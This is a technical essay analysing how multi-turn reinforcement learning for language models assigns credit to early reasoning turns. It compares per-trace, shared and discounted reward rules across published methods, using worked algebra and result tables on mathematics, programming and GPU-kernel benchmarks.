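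Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found a related effect in the model family that Reasoning Cache uses. They trained a model on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 problems that it already solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below what it reached when trained on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of training to keep improving performance on problems that already yield reward at the expense of those that don't. Both experiments used single-turn training, and neither counted how often the model produced anything like a survey. The results make the spread plausible but don't show that it happens to exploratory turns.

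### What later turns learn to read

The 0.70 in the example can change, because it depends on how well the model can use a survey's summary. The turn-2 part of the gradient averages over the summaries that turn 1 produces, so a share $q$ of it comes from surveys and the rest from direct attempts. If $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the model gets a tenth as much practice at continuing from a list of untried options.

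Suppose training meanwhile raises the success rate after a direct attempt from 0.40 to 0.65, and the rate after a survey stays at 0.70. The survey's benefit shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05. An engineer who then switched to rewarding the final answer would see little gain from surveys, even if practice would have made them far more useful.

The algebra implies a loss of practice but not necessarily a loss of skill, because practice with one kind of summary may help with another. A test by Wu and colleagues provides some evidence of this. They ran RCT-4B in Recursive Self-Aggregation, in which a model repeatedly merges several of its earlier solutions. RCT-4B scored 70.2% on HMMT without the Reasoning Cache loop, compared with 66.3% for the untrained model and 64.8% for the one with standard RL training. It had never trained on merging solutions, so at least some of its skill at reading summaries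 carried over. The older summaries in the replay buffer should also slow the decline in skill.

### Sparse rewards and lost variety

Two other problems look similar but call for different remedies. One is *sparse reward*, where successes are too rare to learn from. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that identical rewards left no learning signal in 28 to 45% of training batches on mathematics. In the example with four direct attempts and four surveys, by contrast, about 80% of groups contain at least one correct answer, so the signal is plentiful, but it discourages surveys.

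A per-trace reward is denser than a reward for the final answer because it scores every turn. This is partly why *MTDrive* (2026), a driving system that refines its plan over several turns, scores each turn separately. The paper's other reason is that a poor first turn should not earn credit for a good second one. Withholding that credit is sensible unless the first turn helped the second succeed, but a per-turn score withholds it in either case. Fixing short-sightedness can also make rewards sparser. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that sets all rewards in the first few episodes to zero, and notes that this may help where chasing an immediate reward would prevent useful exploration.

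The other problem is that the samples that training compares lose random variety, which is different from losing deliberate exploration. Reinforcement learning on correct answers doesn't always reduce this variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same kind of reinforcement learning. The training increased the variety of meaning on most tasks in the line that reasons at length before answering, but in the other line it removed 37% of the original model's variety on a set of school mathematics problems.

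Adding randomness would not supply the missing term, and it may not help the model solve more hard problems either. *POPE* tested a bonus for less predictable word choices. The randomness grew out of control early in training, and the model solved hardly any more of the hard problems than it did without the bonus.

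## When is a per-trace reward good enough?

A per-trace reward does harm only if the best way to begin differs from the way most likely to produce a correct answer immediately. Wu and colleagues expect the two to be the same on the kind of problem they designed Reasoning Cache (RC) for. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about programming, arguing that the model can always produce a correct program in the next turn, whatever it has written so far, so training never needs to account for later turns.

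### Steady progress

Wu and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers also encourages the model to produce intermediate results and partial analyses, which pass into the summary and help the next turn. Training from summaries then gives the model practice at using them. So if each round of summarising and reasoning makes "roughly monotonic progress toward a solution", improving every step is enough to improve the whole trajectory.

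A weak reading of monotonic progress is that accuracy rises from one turn to the next, but this isn't enough for the argument. In the earlier two-turn example, accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.40 after a direct attempt and from 0.05 to 0.70 after a survey. The per-trace reward favours the direct attempt, even though its final answer is less likely to be correct. The argument holds only if whatever makes a turn more likely to be correct also makes later turns more likely to be correct. RC's accuracy rises with the number of turns, but that supports only the weak reading.

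A little algebra shows when the stronger condition holds. For one way of beginning, let $p$ be the chance that turn 1 is correct, $w$ the chance that turn 2 is correct after turn 1 has failed, and $\bar V$ the overall chance that turn 2 is correct. Suppose the model never abandons a right answer once it has one. Then the final answer is wrong only if both turns fail:

$$1 - \bar V = (1-p)(1-w)$$

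For the direct attempt, $p = 0.30$ and $\bar V = 0.40$, so $w$ is about 0.14. For the survey, $w$ is about 0.68. If $w$ were the same for both, the one with the larger $p$ would also have the larger $\bar V$, and the per-trace reward would favor the better one. The conflict arises because a failed survey helps the next turn much more than a failed direct attempt does.

The success rate matters as well. With the survey's numbers and the direct attempt's $w$ unchanged, if the problem becomes easy enough that direct attempts succeed more than 65% of the time, they also lead to the better final answer and the conflict disappears.

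### What the summaries have to carry

Wu and colleagues also assume that a summary is a sufficient record of the reasoning so far and that the model can extract everything useful from it. Neither assumption is guaranteed. When they varied summary length, the untrained model did worse with very short summaries and best with two paragraphs or more. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialist reasoning model, sometimes did not use the summaries it received and left key details out of those it wrote, and it gained less from the loop.

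Even a perfect summary can include only what the trace found. If the first trace on Mark's problem builds a total around 576 and stops, the summariser can't report what 784 would have given. Good summaries are necessary for the argument, but they don't remove the need for a survey.

The RC paper predicts that RC will struggle on *search-heavy* problems, where the model must pick the best of many possibilities. It describes a solution as a graph, with conclusions and intermediate results as points and logical steps as links. In much of mathematics and science, the points form loosely connected clusters, and a summary can compress each cluster into a few lines. A search is hard to compress because the model needs to know exactly which candidates it has tried. Mark's problem has only three candidates, which fit in a sentence, but three thousand would not fit in 2,048 tokens.

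This weakness comes more from the summaries than from the reward. If the summary drops most of a survey's findings, the survey does little to help the next turn, so a reward for later success would give it little credit.

Very hard problems are a better objection to the per-trace reward, because direct attempts seldom succeed there and information matters more. But looking one turn ahead may not be enough on those problems either. Wu and colleagues ran one trial in which they rewarded a summary with the share of follow-up traces that solved the problem. Training on this reward alone left the model no better than the untrained one. Combining it with the usual objective worked better, but not as well as the usual objective alone. They attribute this to credit assignment, because an accurate, informative summary scores 0 if the problem is too hard to finish in one more turn.

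### One-step recoverability

Jain and colleagues study a task in which a model writes a program, sees the results of running it on public tests, and revises it. The trajectory ends when a program passes the public tests or the turns run out. The program then counts as correct if it passes private tests. They justify the single-turn reward in their training method, μCode, with a property called *one-step recoverability*.

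The definition uses the advantage of an ideal policy. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. For Jain and colleagues, a task is one-step recoverable if, for every state and action,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) \le 1$$

They argue that programming qualifies because a program's correctness depends only on the problem. An ideal policy can write a correct program from any state, so it doesn't need the history.

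The idea comes from *imitation learning*, where a learner copies an expert. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a simple example with one good state, where the loss is 0, and other states, where the loss is 1 per step. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, so it makes about $\varepsilon T$ errors. If it can return to the good state after one step, each error adds about 1 to the loss, and the total is on the order of $\varepsilon T$. If it can never return, an error can add 1 for every remaining step, and the total grows to the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. With 100 steps and a 0.1% error rate, these totals are 0.1 and 10, ignoring constants. If recovery takes $k$ steps, the total falls in between, at about $k\varepsilon T$.

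The smaller loss also depends on how the learner trains. Even in the one-step case, a learner that only copies the expert's demonstrations can lose on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$, because it never sees the states that its own mistakes lead to. μCode collects states from the model's own attempts, and Jain and colleagues prove a bound for it of order $\varepsilon T$ plus a term for how quickly the model learns during training. They contrast this with $\varepsilon T^2$ for unrecoverable tasks, a figure they take from *Of Moments and Matching* (2021).

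### Does the definition exclude anything?

No action can beat the best available one, so an ideal policy's advantage is never above 0. The condition $A^* \le 1$ holds for every task and excludes nothing. The proof needs something else, namely that no single action loses more than 1. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, a later method that builds on μCode, state the condition properly:

$$-1 \le A^*(s,a) \le 0$$

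The lower bound can exclude a task only if rewards add up over several turns. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) defines a recoverability parameter as the most reward that one action can lose, and places it between 0 and the total reward available. In μCode's set-up, a correct program earns a reward of 1 and ends the trajectory, so the total is at most 1 and no action can lose more than that. Even a game in which one wrong opening move makes winning impossible would count as one-step recoverable if a win earned 1. If the game instead gave a reward of 1 in each of ten turns, the wrong opening would lose 10, and the lower bound would exclude the game.

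The survey example also passes the stricter test. If only the second answer counts, the direct attempt has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, well inside the bounds. The per-trace reward still favours the direct attempt, even though it lowers the success rate on the second answer by 30 percentage points. So short-sighted training can do badly even on a task that satisfies the definition.

The argument depends more on the claim about history, which is true of the ideal policy. The same reasoning applies to any problem with a fixed answer. An ideal policy would answer 855 to Mark's problem in its first turn, without needing surveys, summaries or test results. But a real model that solves a problem 30% of the time may depend heavily on what it found in earlier turns.

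The bound uses $\varepsilon$ to account for the difference between a real model and the expert, but it is uninformative when that difference is large. Suppose the expert is always right and the model is right 30% of the time in every state it reaches. Their probabilities then differ by at least 1.4 on the proof's scale of 0 to 2. Over three turns, the bound is at least 4.2, but the loss can't exceed 1.

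Chen and colleagues instead limit how far the trained model may move from a *reference model*, the one that wrote the stored trajectories. They measure this distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and prove that under a limit of $\eta$, optimising one turn at a time loses at most on the order of $T\sqrt{\eta}$. The proof doesn't need recoverability because a model that stays close to the reference will reach nearly the same states, so the stored states are a good substitute for the ones it would reach.

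That is a good reason to reuse old trajectories, but a weak reason to think foresight is unnecessary. Within a tight divergence limit, every model behaves much like the reference, including the best far-sighted one, and a model that learned to survey much more often would probably exceed the limit. The guarantee is also loose. The measured divergence stayed below 0.0005 during training, and using that value as the limit with three turns gives a full bound of about 0.25 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. And the measurement is an average, whereas the theorem requires the limit to hold in every state.

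### Results on programming

The experiments are better evidence than the theory. μCode first lets the model attempt each problem over several turns. It then trains a verifier to score programs and picks the highest-scoring program for each problem. Finally, it trains the model to write that program from every state the model reached on the problem, including the opening one, so early turns get no credit for helping later ones.

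Jain and colleagues trained Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They tested the models on another 500 MBPP problems and the 164 problems of HumanEval, with up to three turns per problem. Their main trained baseline, Multi-STaR, learns from whole trajectories that end in a correct program, so it can also reinforce useful early turns. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

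| Method | Programs per turn | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | **38.9** | 29.3 | 58.9 | **60.4** |
| Multi-STaR | 1 | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode | 1 | 37.9 | **35.4** | **62.3** | 57.9 |
| Untrained | best of 5 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| Multi-STaR | best of 5 | 47.9 | 39.6 | 68.6 | **63.2** |
| μCode | best of 5 | **50.7** | **41.7** | **68.8** | 62.2 |

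With one program per turn, μCode scores below the untrained model on MBPP at the smaller size and on HumanEval at the larger size, where it also scores below Multi-STaR. When the model writes five programs per turn and the software picks the best, μCode is clearly ahead at the smaller size, but at the larger size it is level on MBPP and a point behind on HumanEval. A point on HumanEval is fewer than two problems, so the losses and several of the wins are small.

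Jain and colleagues did not train a baseline with multi-turn reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show whether a reward that accounts for later turns would have done better. When they replaced the programs that the learned verifier ranked highest with ones that the tests had confirmed as correct, the smaller model did worse. Some of μCode's gain over Multi-STaR therefore comes from using the verifier to choose programs rather than from the single-turn reward.

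COBALT, which Chen and colleagues released in February 2026, is closer to RC. A reference model writes trajectories of up to three turns, and COBALT cuts them into partial trajectories. The model being trained then writes only the next program for each one, and its GRPO reward depends mainly on whether that program passes hidden tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 175 recent programming problems, this training raised one eight-billion-parameter model's score from 22.7% to 31.7% and another's, Qwen3 8B, from 32.3% to 38.5%. Both models kept improving for up to eight revisions, beyond the three turns used in training.

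Another team had published results for Qwen3 8B trained with two forms of multi-turn reinforcement learning. Those models wrote better first programs than COBALT, at 28.4% and 29.1% against 26.8%, but after three revisions COBALT led with 34.9% against 30.5% and 33.1%. COBALT, which was trained with the short-sighted reward, therefore improved most from turn to turn. This is the best evidence here that such a reward need not damage multi-turn skill. However, the teams used different training data and settings, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a controlled one. They wrote in the abstract of an earlier version, *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, that COBALT "outperforms" these baselines, but they now write that it matches them.

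COBALT also tests recoverability in a real model. Chen and colleagues grouped 250 problems by how many of the reference model's 16 trajectories contained a correct program and compared Qwen3 8B before and after COBALT training.

| Trajectories with a correct program | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1% | 7.9% | +5.8 |
| 25–50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | +27.4 |
| 50–75% | 52.2% | 68.5% | +16.3 |
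| Over 75% | 87.4% | 92.6% | +5.1 |

Every group improved, but the hardest problems stayed mostly unsolved. All 250 problems are one-step recoverable in principle, since each has a correct program, but the benefit depended on how often the model could find it. The researchers also discarded every training trajectory without a correct program, which favoured recoverable cases and removed many of the problems on which surveys might have mattered most. They acknowledge that a single turn may not correct a trajectory with too little information or a basic misunderstanding of the problem, and they don't offer COBALT as a replacement for exploration.

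Another experiment shows directly that these models depend on their history. In 184 problems, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that some of the feedback was false. A policy that depended only on the problem would have ignored this feedback. Instead, the accuracy of the COBALT-trained Qwen3 8B fell from 47.0% on its first program to 41.4% after eight revisions, often because the model reinterpreted the problem to fit the false test. With examples of false feedback added to the training, accuracy rose over the revisions to 50.5%. A single-turn reward was enough to teach the model to recover from false feedback, though accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell slightly.

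A per-trace reward suits programming because even a failed direct attempt can give the next turn useful information. A wrong program still produces a test result, which often points to the error. A wrong answer in RC produces no outside feedback, so the next turn has only what the model worked out for itself. A per-trace reward doesn't always suit programming, though, since weak early programs led to fast ones in the work of Baronio and colleagues.

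### Conditions to check

A per-trace reward is probably good enough if the model can undo its early mistakes and either a single turn often solves the task or failed attempts give the model as much information as exploratory turns would. An engineer can check each of these conditions before training.

- **How often can one turn succeed?** In the worked example the per-trace reward became harmless once direct attempts succeeded 65% of the time. The threshold will differ elsewhere, and it applies to each problem separately. An average of 70% could hide a set in which the model always solves seven problems out of ten and never solves the other three.
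- **Do failed attempts inform as well as surveys do?** Take wrong first turns of both kinds on the same problems, continue from each, and compare how often the next turn succeeds. Test results and error messages make a favourable answer more likely. If the model has only its own summary to go on, there is less reason to assume one.
- **Can later turns undo early mistakes?** Look for trajectories that repeat an early error or abandon a correct answer. A per-trace reward gives 0 both to a tentative wrong guess and to a confident false claim that misleads every later turn, so it can't teach the model to prefer the less damaging mistake.

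## How can an early turn be paid for later success?

If failed first attempts provide little useful information for the next turn, an engineer can reward early turns based on what happens after them. Two rules do this without an extra model. One gives every turn the same final reward, as in *InftyThink+*. The other gives each turn credit for discounted future rewards, as in *Kevin*, a model that writes GPU programs.

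### One reward for the whole trajectory

In Yan and colleagues' system, the model ends each round with either a summary, which starts another round, or a final answer. The software samples eight trajectories for each problem. A trajectory stops when the model gives an answer, breaks the required format or reaches the fifth round.

GRPO then compares the eight trajectories by the verdicts on their last outputs. Write $o_i^j$ for the text of round $j$ in trajectory $i$, $n_i$ for the number of rounds and $\hat A_i$ for the trajectory's advantage. Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each step, the update follows

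$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|o_i^j|}\;\sum_{i=1}^{8}\hat A_i\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i^j\mid x, s_i^{j-1})$$

where $|o_i^j|$ is the length of the round in tokens. A first round that ends in a useful summary gets the same push per token as the round that states the answer. The summaries are part of $o_i^j$, so training also changes how the model writes them. In Reasoning Cache a summary is only ever part of the prompt.

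The paper defines the advantage in two ways. The main text compares trajectories, while the appendix compares rounds, so a five-round trajectory counts five times in the average. If four correct trajectories take two rounds each and four wrong ones take five, comparing trajectories gives the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Comparing rounds gives about +1.58 and −0.63.

Yan and colleagues also tried multiplying the verdict by an efficiency reward that favours fewer rounds:

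$$R_{\text{eff}} = 1-\left(\frac{n-1}{5}\right)^2$$

A correct trajectory earns 1 if it takes one round, and 0.96, 0.84, 0.64 or 0.36 if it takes two, three, four or five. An incorrect one earns 0 regardless of length. A first-round survey that leads to the right answer in round 2 with probability 0.70 earns 0.67 on average, compared with 0.30 for a one-round attempt that succeeds 30% of the time. But a five-round plan with the same 70% chance earns only 0.25 on average, so a shared reward with this factor can still discourage a long investigation.

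The table shows average accuracy (%) on two years of AIME, the MATH500 problem set and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In the "one long response" rows, the model reasons without summaries.

| Model and procedure | Before RL | RL on correctness | RL with efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, one long response | 41.7 | 47.3 | – |
| 1.5 billion parameters, InftyThink+ | 44.1 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
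| 4 billion parameters, one long response | 53.8 | 57.1 | – |
| 4 billion parameters, InftyThink+ | 53.7 | 58.7 | 56.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score by 9.9 points when the model worked in rounds and by 5.6 when it wrote one long response. The larger model gained 5.0 and 3.3 points, respectively. The efficiency reward cut the smaller model's average output from about 20,000 tokens to 10,700, but it also lowered the model's score by 3.4 points. The drop was 1.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 on AIME 2024. This would make sense if harder problems need the extra rounds, but AIME 2025 is about as hard as AIME 2024 and the drop there was only 2.9.

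The best evidence on whether the shared reward improved the early rounds, or only the last one, comes from swapping the summaries. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 32.4% on AIME 2024 with summaries written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 29.5% with its own. After training, it scored 48.4% with Qwen's summaries and 50.9% with its own. Part of this change may have occurred because a model that trains on its own summaries may learn to use them better than another model's. Still, the result contrasts with the trial in which Wu and colleagues rewarded summaries for success one turn later and got worse results. A reward based on the trajectory's final outcome can credit an informative summary even if the answer takes three more rounds to arrive. That could explain the difference, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

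### What InftyThink+ can and cannot show about per-trace rewards

None of these results shows that a shared reward beats a per-trace one. Yan and colleagues had no per-trace baseline, and adding one would be awkward because a round that ends in a summary contains no answer to check. For the same reason, an early round in InftyThink+ never has to give up accuracy to gather information. The conflict between a survey and a direct attempt arises in Reasoning Cache because every trace must give an answer.

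Comparing benchmark scores across the two papers doesn't isolate the effect of the reward rule either, because the models' starting points, training data and trace lengths differ. On the November 2025 HMMT, RCT-4B scores 66.3%, up from 39.8% on a single trace, while the smaller InftyThink+ model scores 21.7%, up from 12.2% before reinforcement learning. It is fair to conclude that a shared reward can train a model that reasons through summaries, and that the full method gains more than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but how much of the gain comes from the reward rule is unknown.

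A fair test would train one model in the Reasoning Cache loop once with each reward. Eight trajectories of three turns take 24 units of computation, against 19 for a Reasoning Cache step, where a unit is, as before, the attention computation for one 16,000-token trace. The extra computation would not be a great obstacle, but the trajectories would provide less information per unit, because they yield eight verdicts in one group, while a Reasoning Cache step yields 16 in two groups.

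Credit would also reach only as far as the third turn, while Reasoning Cache runs for 12 or more turns at test time. The replay buffer can't change this. It lets training start from a late summary, but the traces that led to that summary come from an earlier pass and get none of the new reward. Running all eight trajectories to turn 12 would take 96 units.

### A discounted reward for GPU programs

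Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to replace operations in the PyTorch software library with custom GPU programs, known as kernels. A kernel that gives wrong results scores 0. A correct one scores

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{\text{running time of the PyTorch version}}{\text{running time of the kernel}}$$

so a correct kernel that is exactly as fast as PyTorch scores 1.3. During training, the model wrote 16 trajectories of four turns for each task.

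They dropped the greedy rule, which gives each turn only its own score, because it gave weak early kernels no credit for the fast ones that followed. They also tried using the trajectory's best score, but this ignores what each turn contributed. It also wastes data, because turns after the best one can't have helped produce it and the software would have to discard them. They didn't want to use the last score either, because a model that tries something ambitious in turn 4 may break a kernel that worked in turn 3.

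Their solution was the discounted future reward, which adds up the current and later scores. They compared this sum with a maximum over the same discounted scores:

$$R_t^{\text{max}} = \max_{i=t,\dots,T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

The sum favours several good kernels, and the maximum favours one very good kernel. The paper includes a longer run from testing whose first four turns illustrate how these training rules would differ in scoring. In turn 1, the model wrote a correct kernel 1.06 times as fast as PyTorch. Turn 2 did not compile. In turn 3, the model reordered some loops to make better use of memory, but got the order wrong and slowed the kernel to 0.61 times PyTorch's speed. In turn 4, it tried the same idea again and reached 1.19 times PyTorch's speed.

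| Rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 1.36 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.49 |
| Best score in the trajectory | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 2.71 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 1.49 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.49 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

Turn 3 is the closest here to an exploratory turn. The sum with γ = 0.4 raises it from well below turn 4 to slightly above it. The maximum with γ = 0.4 leaves it at its own score, because 0.4 × 1.49 is less than that score. Turn 2 gains under all four discounted rules, although nothing in the published account suggests that the failed compilation helped.

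Baronio and colleagues found that the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, despite a weaker first turn, and that the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better when there were fewer turns. They plotted these results without repeating the runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

They compared the final model with one trained on single kernels. Both tests in the table allow 128 kernels for each of 100 tasks that neither model had seen. A task with no correct kernel counts as a speedup of zero.

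| Test | Measure | Multi-turn training | Single-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 runs of 8 turns | Tasks with a correct kernel | 82% | 82% |
| 16 runs of 8 turns | Mean speedup of the best kernel | 1.10× | 0.85× |
| 128 runs of 1 turn | Tasks with a correct kernel | 76% | 73% |
| 128 runs of 1 turn | Mean speedup of the best kernel | 0.65× | 0.70× |

With eight turns, the multi-turn model solved no more tasks but found faster kernels. With one turn, its kernels were slightly slower, which is consistent with it having learned to rely on revision.

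This comparison changes the training set-up as well as the reward rule. The single-turn model never saw its earlier kernels or their test results during training, and it trained on 16 kernels per task at each step, while the multi-turn model trained on 64. Practice at using feedback could account for much of the gain. The natural control is multi-turn training with the greedy rule, which Baronio and colleagues tried but published no scores for.

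In the more recent *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) report very good results on GPU programs without mentioning any forward-looking reward. They let a model revise each program up to five times. Their reward adds a program's test results and speed to a score from a small network, which predicts from the structure of the code how fast it will run. The formula covers one program at a time, with no discount and no sum over later turns. On KernelBench, the benchmark that Baronio and colleagues also used, they report correct programs for 93% of tasks and a mean speedup of 6.41×, compared with 82% and 1.10× for Kevin. Better measurement of each program evidently helped a lot, since their figures fall to 84% and 4.3× without the structural score.

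The comparison with Kevin is questionable. Mahmud and colleagues report results for five samples per task on KernelBench's 250 tasks, but their two figures for Kevin are identical to those Baronio and colleagues published for 16 long runs on a different set of 100 tasks. Mahmud and colleagues' figures for the untrained Qwen3-32B, 56% and 0.53×, also match the published ones for QwQ-32B, a different model.

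### How much must later success count?

The threshold of 5/6 for γ in the two-turn example comes from setting the survey's discounted sum against the direct attempt's:

$$0.05 + 0.70\gamma > 0.30 + 0.40\gamma, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > \frac{0.25}{0.30} \approx 0.83$$

The numerator is the accuracy lost now by surveying, and the denominator is the accuracy gained later. At γ = 0.4 the direct attempt still scores higher than the survey, 0.46 to 0.33, so training with Kevin's discount would still make surveys rarer.

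With the maximum, the survey becomes the better choice at a lower γ than with the sum. Assume again that the model never abandons a right answer. The sum then counts a successful direct attempt twice, once in turn 1 and again, at a discount, when turn 2 repeats the answer, while the maximum counts it once. Under the maximum, the average reward is $0.30 + 0.10\gamma$ for a direct attempt and $0.05 + 0.65\gamma$ for a survey, so the survey does better once γ exceeds about 0.45. Each cell below gives the direct attempt's average reward first and the survey's second.

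| Rule | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 | Survey wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.75 | γ = 0.83 |
| Maximum | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.70 | γ = 0.45 |

With γ = 1, the maximum gives the same averages as a shared final reward, 0.40 and 0.70. With the sum of all the turns' rewards, the survey's advantage is never more than 0.05. Summing may therefore do little to encourage exploratory turns, because it also rewards being right early.

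Longer trajectories favor the survey if its benefit lasts. With γ = 0.8, two later turns are enough to make up for the 0.25 lost by surveying, because their combined weight is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, and 1.44 × 0.30 is about 0.43. No number of later turns is enough with γ = 0.4, because the weights (0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on) add up to less than 0.67, and 0.67 × 0.30 is only about 0.20.

A discount of 0.4 probably worked for GPU programs because the model lost so little when an early kernel failed. Before training, only 11% of QwQ-32B's eight-turn runs contained a correct kernel, so in most first turns the model had no score to lose, and even a heavily discounted later success could make an experiment worthwhile. On a task where the model could already write a correct kernel at PyTorch's speed, an experiment that failed in turn 1 would lose a score of 1.3. To make up for that, it would have to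 raise the score in each of the three later turns by about 2.1. A discount factor that works on GPU programs is therefore a poor guide for mathematics problems on which a quick answer is often right.

### Several continuations from the same early turn

Both rules judge an early turn by the one continuation that happened to follow it, so a lucky second turn can make a poor first turn look good. *MURPHY* (2025), a method for programming tasks, samples several continuations instead. The model writes eight programs and the software tests them. For each program that fails, the model sees the test results and writes eight revisions, which makes up to 72 programs in all. A program's own reward $r(v)$ is the share of tests that it passes. The software then works backwards and gives each failed program $v$ an adjusted reward $\tilde r(v)$, based on its revisions $u$, by one of two rules:

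$$\tilde r(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u}\tilde r(u)\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde r(v) = \frac{r(v) + \gamma\,\operatorname{mean}_{u}\tilde r(u)}{2}$$

The division by 2 applies to training with two turns, where GRPO compares the eight first programs with one another and the eight revisions of each failed program with one another.

Suppose a first program fails every test, and three of its eight revisions pass all of them while the other five pass none. The maximum gives the first program 1, as much as a program that was right the first time. The mean with γ = 1 gives it 0.19, and could give it at most 0.5 even if every revision passed. In the survey example, that cap would raise the threshold for γ to 0.91. The maximum, by contrast, can give too much credit. If the feedback from a failed program gives each revision a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time,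 so this feedback earns almost as much credit as feedback that makes success nearly certain.

The experiments include a multi-turn GRPO baseline with a shared final reward and matched compute, as well as μCode, Jain and colleagues' method, which rewards each program only for its own result. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within three attempts. *MURPHY* uses the maximum.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | μCode | Shared final reward | *MURPHY* |
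|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | HumanEval | 46.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 | **52.2** |
| OLMo-2 7B | MBPP | 29.6 | 31.6 | 33.6 | **39.7** |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HumanEval | 80.1 | 83.3 | 82.1 | **86.6** |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MBPP | 53.9 | 56.2 | 58.5 | **62.0** |
| Qwen3-4B | HumanEval | 93.5 | 94.1 | 93.8 | **95.7** |
| Qwen3-4B | MBPP | 70.9 | 71.9 | 71.4 | **73.3** |

The shared reward and μCode are tied, with each scoring higher than the other in three rows. This is the closest result described so far to a direct comparison between a far-sighted and a short-sighted reward on the same models, but it is not a clean comparison because μCode also imitates programs that a learned verifier selects. *MURPHY* beats both in every row. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, with up to five attempts, it solved 24.3%, compared with 20.1% for μCode and 19.1% for the shared reward.

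Passing credit back is one possible reason for *MURPHY*'s lead. Another is that its tree compares eight revisions of the same failed program, so differences between first attempts don't affect the comparison. Training with the tree but passing nothing back would separate the two explanations. The published comparison of rules covers only three settings, which are the maximum, the mean with γ at 0.9, and the mean with γ at 1. On Qwen3-1.7B they differ by less than two points, which is about the variation between repeated runs. On OLMo-2 the maximum beats the mean by 10.4 points on HumanEval and 5.3 on MBPP.

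Trees grow quickly with each added turn, and a third turn could raise the number of programs per problem from 72 to 8 + 64 + 512 = 584. Three-turn training also did not clearly help Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 83.9% on HumanEval and 62.2% on MBPP, compared with 86.6% and 62.0% after two-turn training. Using only the most informative 40 of the 72 programs for the update cut the time per step by 21% and lowered scores by less than one point, but the model still had to generate all 72. With reasoning traces of 16,000 tokens, this generation would use the most compute. Methods that estimate a single turn's contribution from repeated continuations have the same problem.

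### The price of looking further ahead

A higher γ brings more rewards into an early turn's total, and each of them is partly luck. Suppose that a trajectory has eight turns and each succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The variance of the first turn's total is then

$$0.25\,\big(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots + \gamma^{14}\big)$$

which is about 0.30 for γ = 0.4, 0.67 for γ = 0.8 and 2.0 for γ = 1. An equally precise estimate of the average needs almost seven times as many samples with γ = 1 as with γ = 0.4. In real trajectories successes tend to come together, which makes the total noisier still.

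Adding turns between an early turn and the reward also weakens the signal, because a trajectory has more time to recover from a poor start. Suppose a group has eight trajectories, four that begin with a survey and four that begin with a direct attempt, and only the last answer earns a reward. If two-turn trajectories succeed 70% of the time after a survey and 40% after a direct attempt, the surveys collect more successes in 71% of such groups and fewer in 10%. If several more turns raise the direct attempts' success rate to 65%, the surveys collect more successes in 41% of groups and fewer in 30%. The average update still favors surveys, but it takes many more problems to detect their advantage.

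Turns that contribute nothing get credit just as haphazardly. If turn 2 of Mark's problem had merely repeated turn 1, a shared reward would still have given it 1 when turn 3 succeeded. Idle turns also appear in failed trajectories, so this credit cancels out with enough samples, but often not with only eight. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that operate apps through dozens of steps, where a step that only looks something up earns as much as one that advances the task.

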